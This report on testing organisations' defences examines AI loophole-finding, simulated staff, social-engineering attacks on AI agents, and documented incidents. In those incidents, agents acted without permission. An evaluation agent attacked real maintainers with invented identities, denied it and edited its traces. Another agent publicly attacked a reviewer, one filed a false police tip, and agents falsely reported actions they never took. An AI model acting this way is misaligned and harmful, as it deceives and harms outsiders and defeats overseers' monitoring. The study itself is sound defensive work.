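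Checking the attempts is expensive because many tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. If o3 screened o1-preview's 36 schemes as accurately as it screened the prepared ones, it would pass about 19, of which 11 would work. But screening invented schemes was harder. When the models graded them from 0 to 3, o3's grades had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with the expert's, so a tax lawyer would still have to read most of them.

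Another approach uses a language model to translate the law into formal rules, which an ordinary program then searches. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that identified two Dutch provisions behind a notorious scheme called the Dutch sandwich. This was an easy test, because the researchers had chosen about a dozen pieces of law with that scheme in mind. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o found an inconsistency in the US tax code when prompted in only one of three ways, and the researchers concluded that reliable detection needs formal rules. But a formal search, like the older planning programs, can find only what somebody has put in the description.

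### Loopholes that regulators have already closed

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested AI on a wider range of rules. They took 32 real sets of rules, covering subjects from share trading to airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A model proposed strategies without being told to look for loopholes, a simulator scored the outcomes, and training rewarded high scores.

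The trained model found 61% of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed, and 91% of its strategies matched one of those loopholes. Another AI model classified the matches, and its labels agreed with those of human judges in 93 of 100 cases.

However, the model may have read about these loopholes before. In the simulation of US drug patents, it found loopholes in the same order that lawmakers and courts had dealt with them, then found some that are still open but that proposed bills would close. This is impressive if the model worked them out itself, but a model that had read about the debate could do the same.

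The researchers also created 20 sets of rules with planted loopholes and rewrote them as rules of fictional worlds, to test the models on rules they had never seen. The trained model found 52% of these loopholes, while a model without the special training found 61% by making many attempts. The training therefore beat every simpler method only on the real rules, which the model may have read about. Even without it, a model can find more than half the loopholes in unfamiliar rules, at least when the loopholes are planted.

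In longer runs, as loopholes were closed, the model kept finding strategies that obeyed the wording of each new rule but preserved the old trick, so a company should search its rules again after every repair. An AI agent that learns from its results in a job full of rules might also go rogue, learning to exploit the rules without anyone asking it to. When the models were asked to criticize their own strategies, they flagged only 37% of the loopholes, so such an agent may not recognize what it is doing.

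### Two signatures from one person

Suppose Tarn has these three rules:

- Every payment above $10,000 needs two signatures, one from the clerk and one from the approver.
- When employees are on holiday, their deputies take over all their duties.
- The clerk and the approver are each other's deputies.

Two rules that are each sensible can together let one person approve a payment alone. Suppose one rule requires a clerk and an approver to sign every payment, and another lets each act as the other's deputy during leave. When the approver is on holiday, the clerk can sign in both roles without breaking either rule. If the clerk and the approver each take 25 days off at different times, one person holds both roles on 50 of about 250 working days. A tester who sent a false invoice on a random working day would have an 80% chance of missing the gap.

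Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, suits this kind of problem because it looks for accidents in which every part works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the people or machines that control each action, then asks how each action could cause harm if they take it, fail to take it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. At Tarn, the action is the second signature, which does harm if the person giving it also prepared the payment.

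Tarn can fix this with one sentence saying that two different people must sign and that the finance director covers for whoever is away. It can also search its records for payments that one person has already signed twice.

Language models can do much of the listing. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on analyses that engineers had already done. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of failure, so that the model can't skip one. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, though some of that spread will come from the systems rather than the models. The paper warns that such tools can cite safety standards that don't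 exist and write requirements too vague to test.

These studies dealt mainly with engineered systems. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT to look for errors in a finance process. That study is closer to Tarn's case but covers only one process.

Sorting a long list of findings also takes time. At ten minutes each, Tarn would need about 30 hours to sort 183 findings. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) reports that a model flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, 45% of them vague terms such as "reasonable timeframe". Lawmakers often choose vague words on purpose, to leave room for judgment. Repeated runs on five of the laws gave nearly the same mix of categories, which shows that the model is consistent but not that a lawyer would agree with it.

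### A company staffed by language models

Simulating staff can show how an incident might unfold among people who talk to each other, which a search of the rules can't. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulated a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees, for a month. Language models played the employees, each of whom had a job, a personality, an email account and an isolated virtual computer. The simulated employees planned their days, held meetings and worked towards a shared goal, such as making a video game. The researchers gave some of them a harmful objective to pursue alongside their normal duties, covering 15 types of insider incident.

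Chimera was built to produce activity logs for training software that detects insider threats, because real companies rarely share theirs. Five security experts rated the realism of 100 log entries from each of three datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. Chimera's entries averaged 4.20, compared with 4.25 for TWOS, which recorded real people, and 1.78 for CERT, an older synthetic dataset.

TWOS is an odd standard for a normal office, though, because its participants were students in a five-day competition who were active at all hours. The experts also judged whether the entries looked real, not whether a real employee would have acted that way.

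The simulated office behaved very differently depending on the language model. Stand-ins that ran on OpenAI's model averaged 2,829 internal communications, compared with 349 for Google's and 390 for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's stand-ins stopped work at 22:47 on average, at least about three hours later than the others, and sometimes continued until midnight because they couldn't finish revising a document. If Tarn used such a simulation to find out whether a worried clerk would ask a colleague about an odd email, the result could easily depend on which of the three models it chose.

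Detection software also transferred badly from one simulation to another. When Yu and colleagues trained four detectors on CERT and tested them on Chimera's companies, three of the four flagged everything as an attack. Detectors trained on simulated staff could fail in the same way at a real company.

### Do simulated people fail where real people fail?

Chimera's researchers decide in advance which employees will cause an incident, so the simulation can't show who would fall for a trick. Other researchers have used language models to play the victims. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples: Asfour and Murillo (2023) simulated people's responses to phishing, and Kumarage and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to generate personalized conversations in which one side tries to deceive the other.

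Simulated employees can easily give believable responses, but they are useful to Tarn only if they fall for the same emails as real employees. The hospital trial offers a way to check this, because its control group clicked far more often on some of the ten lures than on others. A researcher could show the same emails to simulated staff and see whether the click rates put them in the same order. With only ten emails, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. The published results may also be in the models' training data, so a fair test would need unpublished ones.

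Simulated staff will probably be a poor match for real employees, who often click while thinking about something else, whereas a language model processes the whole email every time. The researcher can tell the model to act tired or busy, but then the researcher has largely decided how careless it will be.

Companies most want to predict how staff will respond to a lesson or a warning banner, and even simulated staff who ranked the emails correctly might respond differently from real staff. Without a check against real people, Tarn can learn very little about its clerk from a simulated click rate. The simulation could still help Tarn rehearse what happens after a click, for example by testing whether the security team can find the right entry in the logs.

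### AI agents with access to money

If an AI agent does the clerk's job, Tarn can test an exact copy of it instead of a stand-in. But research on this is at an early stage. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and security, lists social engineering among the threats to agents and describes work on risks in groups of interacting agents as largely exploratory.

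SEA, a benchmark by He and colleagues, tests whether attackers can talk AI agents into giving away money or information. The agents act as personal assistants with more than 30 simulated apps for tasks such as payments, shopping and office work. GPT-5.4 plays the attacker, which can only send the agents messages. It typically pretends to be someone the user trusts and starts with a small request before asking for more. The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, cover eight areas of life, including the workplace. In one of the other areas, the agent has its own allowance of $100,000 a day.

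An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorized transfer or leaks sensitive information. These are the results for six of the 11 models on the Chinese tasks:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Average loss to the user per task | Share of suspicious claims the agent checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 17.9% |
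| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | ¥1,207 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 9.9% |

The worst conversations cost more than ¥40,000 in simulated money, or about $5,700 at 7 yuan to the dollar. The top two models differ by only two tasks out of 160, too few to show that either is better, but the gap between the top and bottom models is very large.

The English tasks were harder for some models and easier for others. Across the main set of models, the success rate of workplace attacks rose from 31.7% in Chinese to 65.0% in English. He and colleagues attribute this to language and culture, but they designed the two sets of tasks separately, so the English workplace attacks may just be better.

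DeepSeek-v4 checked the most claims and still fell for three quarters of the attacks. Checking helps only if the agent acts on the answer and the answer is true. Attacks succeeded far more often in tasks where the agent had no way to check, and in the hardest tasks an accomplice confirmed the attacker's story. Tarn's rule about phoning suppliers likewise works only if the number on file is genuine.

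Rankings also changed when the attacker added text that tried to override the agent's instructions. The success rate rose to 42.5% against GPT-6 and 68.8% against GPT-5.4, but fell to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, probably because the crude commands made the attack easier for the agent to detect. A company that tested only one kind of attack could choose a model that is more vulnerable to another kind.

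Some agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. He and colleagues counted 195 of these false claims by Claude Opus 4.6 in the 160 Chinese tasks. A manager who read only the agent's messages would think it had dealt with the problem, so Tarn would need to check the record of the agent's actions.

### Training an agent to resist

Adding safety instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. But in a separate test with honest requests, the instructions raised GPT-5.4's refusal rate from 45% to 55%. At that rate, an agent paying Tarn's 200 suppliers would refuse about 110 genuine payments a week. With GLM-5, another model, the instructions reduced the attack success rate from 61.8% to 36.9%, but false claims rose from 187 to 221.

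He and colleagues propose a training method called META-SEA. An AI attacker keeps inventing and improving attacks, while the defender earns rewards for checking claims and penalties for dangerous actions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, and compared it with the original on the Chinese tasks:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 84.3% | 38.8% |
| Average loss to the user per task | ¥3,536 | ¥562 |
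| Suspicious claims checked | 9.9% | 24.7% |
| False claims of having acted | 120 | 37 |

The trained model also refused only 5% of honest requests, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. The improvement is large and brings a small model close to Claude Opus 4.6, but attacks still succeeded more than twice as often as against GPT-6. If each attempt had an independent 38.8% chance of success, an attacker who made five would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The training and test tasks were separate but used the same simulated apps, so the benefit may be smaller in a real payment department.

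AI was much worse at writing the attacks than at carrying them out. The human-designed tasks took about an hour each and succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time. The best set written by a language model succeeded 31.3% of the time, partly because it included requests for unrealistic sums with no buildup. The models received only a topic and a difficulty level, so better guidance might have helped. A company relying on tests written this way would have thought its agent far safer than it was.

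### Cost, safety and validity

| | Searching the rules | Simulating staff | Testing AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Experts to check the findings | Building the company and checking it against real people | About an hour of human work per attack |
| Main danger | Somebody exploits the list of gaps | Managers trust an invented click rate | Somebody reuses the attacks on real agents |
| What a result can establish | That a written rule has a gap | What an incident might look like in the logs | How one agent responds to particular attacks |

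Tarn should start with the written rules, because anyone can confirm the holiday gap by reading three sentences, without an experiment or statistics. Neither searching the rules nor testing simulated staff can show whether real staff follow them. Testing a copy of an AI agent is more convincing than testing simulated staff, if the copy has the same instructions, tools and access as the agent at work. But if every copy responds alike, one successful attack may work on all of them.

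The results of a test that deceives nobody can still help an attacker. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only 5 of their 36 tax schemes, gave the full set to researchers at the US tax authority, and offer the rest to others only under an agreement. Tarn's list of gaps needs similar protection, including from its own software. If an AI agent that processes invoices can also open the folder where Tarn keeps the list, it can find the gaps without searching the rules itself.

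## Case reports: real attacks and AI agents that acted without permission

In July 2026, an AI agent that AISI had given a puzzle on a simulated network spent much of a day and a half trying to get strangers to accept malicious code. These people had nothing to do with the puzzle, and the agent chose them itself, unlike in the tests described above, where people chose the targets. This is the clearest case so far of a rogue agent attacking a human decision point. Human criminals have attacked the same kinds of decision point for years, sometimes successfully.

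### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July, it tested seven models in 122 runs. In ten of these, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. The table combines AISI's counts with the number of runs involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5, taken from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

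| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

For Mythos 5, that is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left, so some of the nine runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

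To measure the most that the models could do, AISI switched off the filters that their developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. It gave the models open internet access, so the agents didn't need to escape from anything. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend.

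In some runs, mistakes in the task instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzle without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the puzzle properly.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions certainly explain how the agents could reach real people. They don't explain why Mythos 5 did so in nine runs while five other models, in the same evaluation, never did in 44. (Some of those models may just have been less capable of it.)

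### A student who needed something for his resume

The most serious attack began when the agent searched the internet for words connected with its task, found a small open-source project, and wrongly took it to be part of the challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code to the project on GitHub, a website where developers share and review software. It then created a second identity to endorse the change and emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names.

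Reuters (2026) identified the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. More than 20 employers had rejected him for summer internships, so he was looking for projects he could help with to improve his resume. He noticed the malicious change in a network-scanning program called myNetwork and posted a public warning.

The agent denied everything, and its second identity, supposedly an engineer in Germany, agreed with it. Demir told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions, and then stood firm. The project's creator eventually agreed with him and rejected the change.

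The code was stopped at the decision point, but the project's ordinary review process deserves only part of the credit. AISI writes that a human maintainer caught the code and refused it, while Reuters reports that the first warning came from an outsider who had no duty to be involved. If one of those internships had come through, the creator might have faced the two friendly engineers alone.

Requiring two approvers helps only if they judge independently, and here the same agent wrote both the proposal and the supposedly independent review. A rule that two people must endorse a change would not protect Tarn's software supplier if anyone with a new account could count as the second person.

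Demir's report didn't end the campaign either. After his warning, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. As in the fifty-person calculation, a report helps much less if the attacker can continue under another name.

AISI considered the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases because it depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for dangerous software, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Opening the code on an ordinary laptop, even out of caution, could have given the agent a real foothold.

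### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. Within an hour, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It later reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record.

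The response was fast, but detection came late. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and general security software caught it, not a tool built to monitor the evaluation. The activity might have continued longer if the agent had not used Tor. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

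That is a procedural weakness in AISI itself. Everyone followed the usual practice, which had become unsafe as the models improved. AISI has since promised finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a solution within its scope.

### Whether the agent knew the people were real

AISI could not tell at first whether the agent understood it was deceiving real people. The agent had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by replaying the incident with a simulated internet.

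On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let some copies of the model continue the task, and asked others directly whether the attack was in scope and would harm anyone.

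With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This makes an honest misunderstanding a poor explanation. It shows that the agent would probably have acted in much the same way if it had known the truth. It doesn't prove that the agent did know the truth in July, because the original summary contained none of these additions.

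Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project had a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human developers use such tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern suggests motivated reasoning, but the setup may partly explain it. The researchers knew the maintainer was real, so they could more easily have overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion.

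Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It also mentioned in its reasoning, more often than the others did, that it might be in a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do if it didn't suspect one.

This is the investigation's most useful result for a company that gives an AI agent a clerk's job. Tarn could ask its invoice agent whether it may change a supplier's bank details without phoning and get the right answer every time, but that would be weak evidence of what the agent does ten hours into a difficult task. Removing the agent's ability to make the change is also a stronger control than a written prohibition. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

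A second AI that monitors the first may not solve the problem, because it may accept the same bad argument. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior for this reason. Their team worked closely with Anthropic while investigating its model, so an outside check would be valuable. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, so that METR can do its own review.

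### An agent that turned on the reviewer

An AI agent can also attack a person who refuses its work. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice and insecurity (Shambaugh, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

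The decision held here too, and the agent later posted an apology. Its anonymous operator denied telling it to write the attack, but outsiders can't verify this. A count of false approvals would record this episode as a complete success for the defense and leave out its effect on the next volunteer. That volunteer now knows that refusing an AI agent can lead to a public attack on their character, and may let a borderline change through to avoid one.

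### A false tip about a murder

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

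In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic failed to detect it and report it to the police for two months. The police called that delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A tip line is harder to protect than a payment desk. Tarn can refuse to change a supplier's bank details until somebody has phoned the supplier, but a police force that demanded proof of identity would lose the frightened witnesses it most wants to hear from. It made more sense to control the agent's access to the website.

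### Two years to become the approver

The closest human parallel to the myNetwork attack is the attack on xz Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. An unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes. In 2022, several accounts with almost no other history complained about the project's slow progress and urged Collin to add another maintainer.

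Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two versions that contained a backdoor.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor that March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then, the malicious versions had reached the testing editions of some Linux systems but not most of the stable editions that businesses use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the same people ran the accounts that pressured Collin, although it seems very likely that they did.

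Both attackers apparently used invented supporters to press a volunteer. The AI agent tried to get one bad change past a reviewer, using identities it had just created, and failed within days. The human attacker spent more than two years earning trust and became the reviewer. An agent as patient as Jia Tan would be much harder to catch than the one Demir met. Piergiorgio Ladisa, who researches software supply-chain security, told Reuters that autonomous agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of such attempts. Patience is hard for a person, who can keep up only a few false friendships at a time, but it may take an AI agent very little effort.

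### Passwords and help desks

Security researchers use the name Scattered Spider for a loose group of mostly young, English-speaking criminals who specialize in deceiving employees. In 2022, the security company Group-IB linked stolen logins from more than 130 organizations to one campaign of text messages and fake login pages. Researchers generally attribute the campaign to Scattered Spider.

In that wave of attacks, employees at Twilio, which runs messaging services, entered their passwords on a fake page, and the attackers reached customer data. At Cloudflare, which protects websites, at least 76 employees received similar messages and three entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because that also required a hardware key.

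About 4% of Cloudflare's staff gave up a password, which is a good result by the standards of the phishing trials. Even so, if each of 76 people independently had a 4% chance of giving one up, the attackers would get at least one password about 95% of the time. The staff made mistakes at roughly the rate a simulation would have predicted, but Cloudflare's procedure made those mistakes harmless.

Other attacks went through the help desk. The American household-products company Clorox had outsourced its help desk to Cognizant, an IT services firm. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff reset passwords for a criminal in August 2023 without checking who was calling, although Clorox had given them a written procedure. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant disputes responsibility and blames Clorox's own security. Press reports have linked the attack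 to Scattered Spider.

If Clorox is right, the rule was adequate and the staff ignored it. The Bank of England also found weak help desks in its 2025 tests, but it blamed insecure protocols. A court may have to decide whether the failure at Clorox came from the rule or from staff ignoring it.

In April 2025, attackers linked by press reports to the same group broke into Marks & Spencer, a British retailer. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated the cost to its operating profit at £300 million. It has not fully explained publicly which check failed, so other companies can learn less from this attack than from the unsuccessful one on Cloudflare.

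### Would an earlier test have found the weakness?

| Case | What failed | What limited the damage | A test that might have found the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | An outdated decision on internet access | General security monitoring | A trial run on a simulated internet |
| myNetwork | No known barrier against false reviewers | An outsider's warning | A faulty change sent with a senior maintainer's consent |
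| xz Utils | One volunteer could hand over control | An engineer's curiosity | Asking who can publish a new version alone |
| Cloudflare | Three employees | Hardware keys | An ordinary phishing simulation |
| Clorox | The identity check, allegedly | Unclear | One authorized phone call |

AISI's case has the best evidence that a test would have worked, because AISI has since built one. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded whether they attacked people who had nothing to do with the task. Several models did so in scenarios that resembled the incident. The idea for the test came from the incident, but nothing else in the design depended on it. Thinking of the possibility was the hard part, as it is with attack trees.

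Anyone could have found the weakness in xz by reading Collin's public messages in 2022, which showed an exhausted volunteer under pressure to share control of a program that much of the internet relied on. But reporting it would not have produced a second trustworthy maintainer. Sending Collin a faulty change, as the University of Minnesota's researchers did to Linux maintainers, would have taken more of his time and tested the wrong thing, since Jia Tan's early changes were useful.

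Clorox's failure was the most expensive in the table and would have been the cheapest to test for. An authorized caller could have asked its help desk for a reset every month at almost no cost. Because Cognizant ran the help desk, Clorox would have needed Cognizant's agreement to such calls, just as Tarn needs its software supplier's agreement before testing code review.

These tests all look more obvious in hindsight than they were. A review of AISI's procedures in June 2026 might have listed open internet access among fifty other concerns, without indicating that it would be the one to matter the following month. A fair judgment of whether a test would have prevented an incident has to consider what else the test would have flagged and how much of that the organization could realistically have fixed.

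### Attacks that never become case reports

None of this evidence shows how often attacks happen or succeed in ordinary life. Suppose criminals call help desks 1,000 times and succeed 20 times. If the public hears about half of the successes and 1% of the failures, it will hear of about 10 of each. Half of the reported attacks will have succeeded, although the true success rate was 2%. AISI's 21% is based on a known total, but it applies only to one model with its filters off, on an unusually hard task.

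Case reports can also understate how often attacks succeed, because the most successful attacks go unnoticed. Freund found the xz back door by investigating a half-second delay that most people would have ignored. We can't tell from that case how many similar back doors are still in place.

Even an organization with complete records can miss incidents in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It found three. Some transcripts with internet access were missing from the search, and Anthropic came across a fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering material for METR. (The best-known case of that summer, in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also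 concerned computers more than people.)

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan that caught only 60% of such incidents would still have a 13% chance of finding all four. Claude might also miss an incident if it believed a false explanation that another copy of Claude gave for its behavior.

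Most companies keep far worse records than this. A help desk usually logs the resets it grants, but a worker who refuses a suspicious caller often hangs up without recording the call. If Tarn also recorded its refusals, it would learn how often people try, and could notice when five callers in one week ask for the approver's password.

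## What testing does to the people tested, and the rules that limit it

A help-desk worker who resets a password for an authorized tester may still get into trouble. CREST, a British research center (not the accreditation body for penetration testers), surveyed organizations on how they punish staff for security mistakes. It found that 63% inform the person's manager, 42% take disciplinary action and 15% name and shame. The survey wasn't limited to phishing, so it doesn't show how many organizations do this after a simulation.

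CREST also ran a laboratory experiment on ways to respond to people who click on a simulated phishing email. The responses ranged from a brief message to a compulsory course or a loss of pay, and all improved participants' later behavior. But participants thought the course and the lost pay relatively unfair, and both seemed to make them more anxious. The course also slowed their work. CREST therefore recommends the brief message. It is probably the least harmful choice, but it may not help much in a real office, since employees in the hospital trial mostly ignored such lessons.

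Punishment may also discourage reporting. This matters most for someone who has just clicked, because they may be the first to know about an attack but have to admit a mistake to report it. CREST's warning about this is plausible, but the field trials haven't properly tested it. Lain and colleagues could have done so in their 2024 study, where some employees who failed received a warning copied to their manager, but they analyzed reporting rates only for the employees they had promised chocolate.

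### Twenty-five people who agreed to talk

Some staff welcome the tests. Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 of the employees they had tested, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three simulations. Most of the 25 thought the exercises were a good idea, and some were relieved to have made their mistake on a harmless email. A minority were annoyed. The interviewees disagreed more about compulsory training, which some considered a burden because they already had too many appointments and courses.

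The company had invited about 200 people, and one in eight took part. Suppose 80 of the 200 resented the tests and 5% of them agreed to talk, compared with 17.5% of the other 120. The researchers would then have met 4 resentful people and 21 others, so 16% of participants would have been resentful, compared with 40% of those invited. The company had also run simulations for years, and Lain and colleagues note that earlier studies found more hostility.

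After the trial, the company told all 4,554 participants about it and gave them 60 days to withdraw their data. Only 14 did, which suggests that few objected strongly, though withdrawing took some effort and wouldn't have exempted anyone from the next simulation.

A relaxed attitude can inflate the click rate. One employee was "100% sure" that two of the emails were bad and opened them anyway, apparently unworried about the consequences. But a company is probably better off with such clicks than with staff who are afraid to report.

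### A $650 bonus that didn't exist

In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing test disguised as an email about a $650 holiday bonus. The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reported that about 500 employees fell for it and learned two days later that they had failed and would have to retake security training. Many families were short of money that year, and GoDaddy apologized to staff who had found the email insensitive.

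GoDaddy's test was realistic, because criminals send false bonus notices too, but the company seems to have learned little that justified the anger. Stories about pay and leave can upset people, but they also get clicks, as the vacation-policy email did in the hospital trial. An AI system told to maximize clicks would probably find such stories within a few rounds. A company can avoid most of this trouble by giving the system a list of banned subjects, such as bonuses, layoffs and illness, though this makes the tests somewhat less realistic.

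### Fire drills and smoke detectors

Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) argues for abandoning surprise tests. Early fire-evacuation tests sometimes surprised people, and were more likely to injure them than to improve their chances of survival. Survival rates rose once buildings had wider doors, better exits and sprinklers, and the tests became announced drills. Google wants phishing tests to change in the same way. The email would state that it is a phishing drill and ask the reader to report it, and the company running the drill would count and time the reports.

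Google also has practical complaints about the annual phishing tests it must run under US government rules for cloud suppliers. The guidance requires it to bypass its own defenses for the tests, so the results exaggerate the risk, and an attacker could use any exception to those defenses that somebody forgets to remove. Google says the tests also flood its security team with needless reports and make employees feel tricked. The complaint about bypassed defenses is weaker where the filters would have missed the emails anyway, as they did in Braunschweig.

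The fire-drill comparison can support either side. McGill's *The value of phishing simulations* uses it to defend fake emails that the university designs to provoke an emotional response. But the comparison has an important flaw, because a fire drill practices what people do after an alarm alerts them, while employees have to recognize a phishing email themselves. An email labeled as a test can't show whether they would.

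| What the company wants to know | Announced drill | Surprise test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff can find the report button | Yes | Partly |
| How long a report takes to reach the security team | Yes | Yes |
| How many staff notice an unlabeled phishing email | No | Yes |
| Whether the clerk phones the supplier on a busy morning | No | Yes |

Suppose 90% of Tarn's staff report the labeled email. The reporting rate for a real attack could still be 15% or 50%, and the drill result wouldn't show which.

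Google would reply that companies should fix their tools and stop measuring people. It says it hasn't had to worry seriously about password phishing for nearly a decade because of defenses such as passkeys, which replace passwords and don't work on fake sites. That is a strong argument about passwords. For changes of bank details, the relevant defense is Google's other recommendation, approval by several people. But if Tarn announces which form is false, it won't learn whether its second approver reads the forms.

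Tarn could combine the two by holding announced drills for everyone and sending one surprise email a year to 100 randomly chosen employees. If 15% of them report it, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is good enough to notice a serious problem. Monthly simulations for all 400 employees would mean 4,800 deceptive emails a year. Lain and colleagues also suggest announcing drills and moving the lessons to separate sessions.

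### Who could authorize a break-in at the courthouse

A tester also needs permission from someone entitled to give it. In 2019, the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract let the testers impersonate staff and enter restricted areas but barred them from forcing doors open or interfering with alarms. Early on September 11, two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for the police.

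They showed the deputies a letter of authorization listing state officials' phone numbers. The deputies reached some of them and seemed satisfied until Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. One official on the list hadn't answered, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. The testers spent nearly 24 hours in jail on burglary charges. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard insisted only he could authorize such work. County officials called the letter invalid because the county owns the courthouse, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*.

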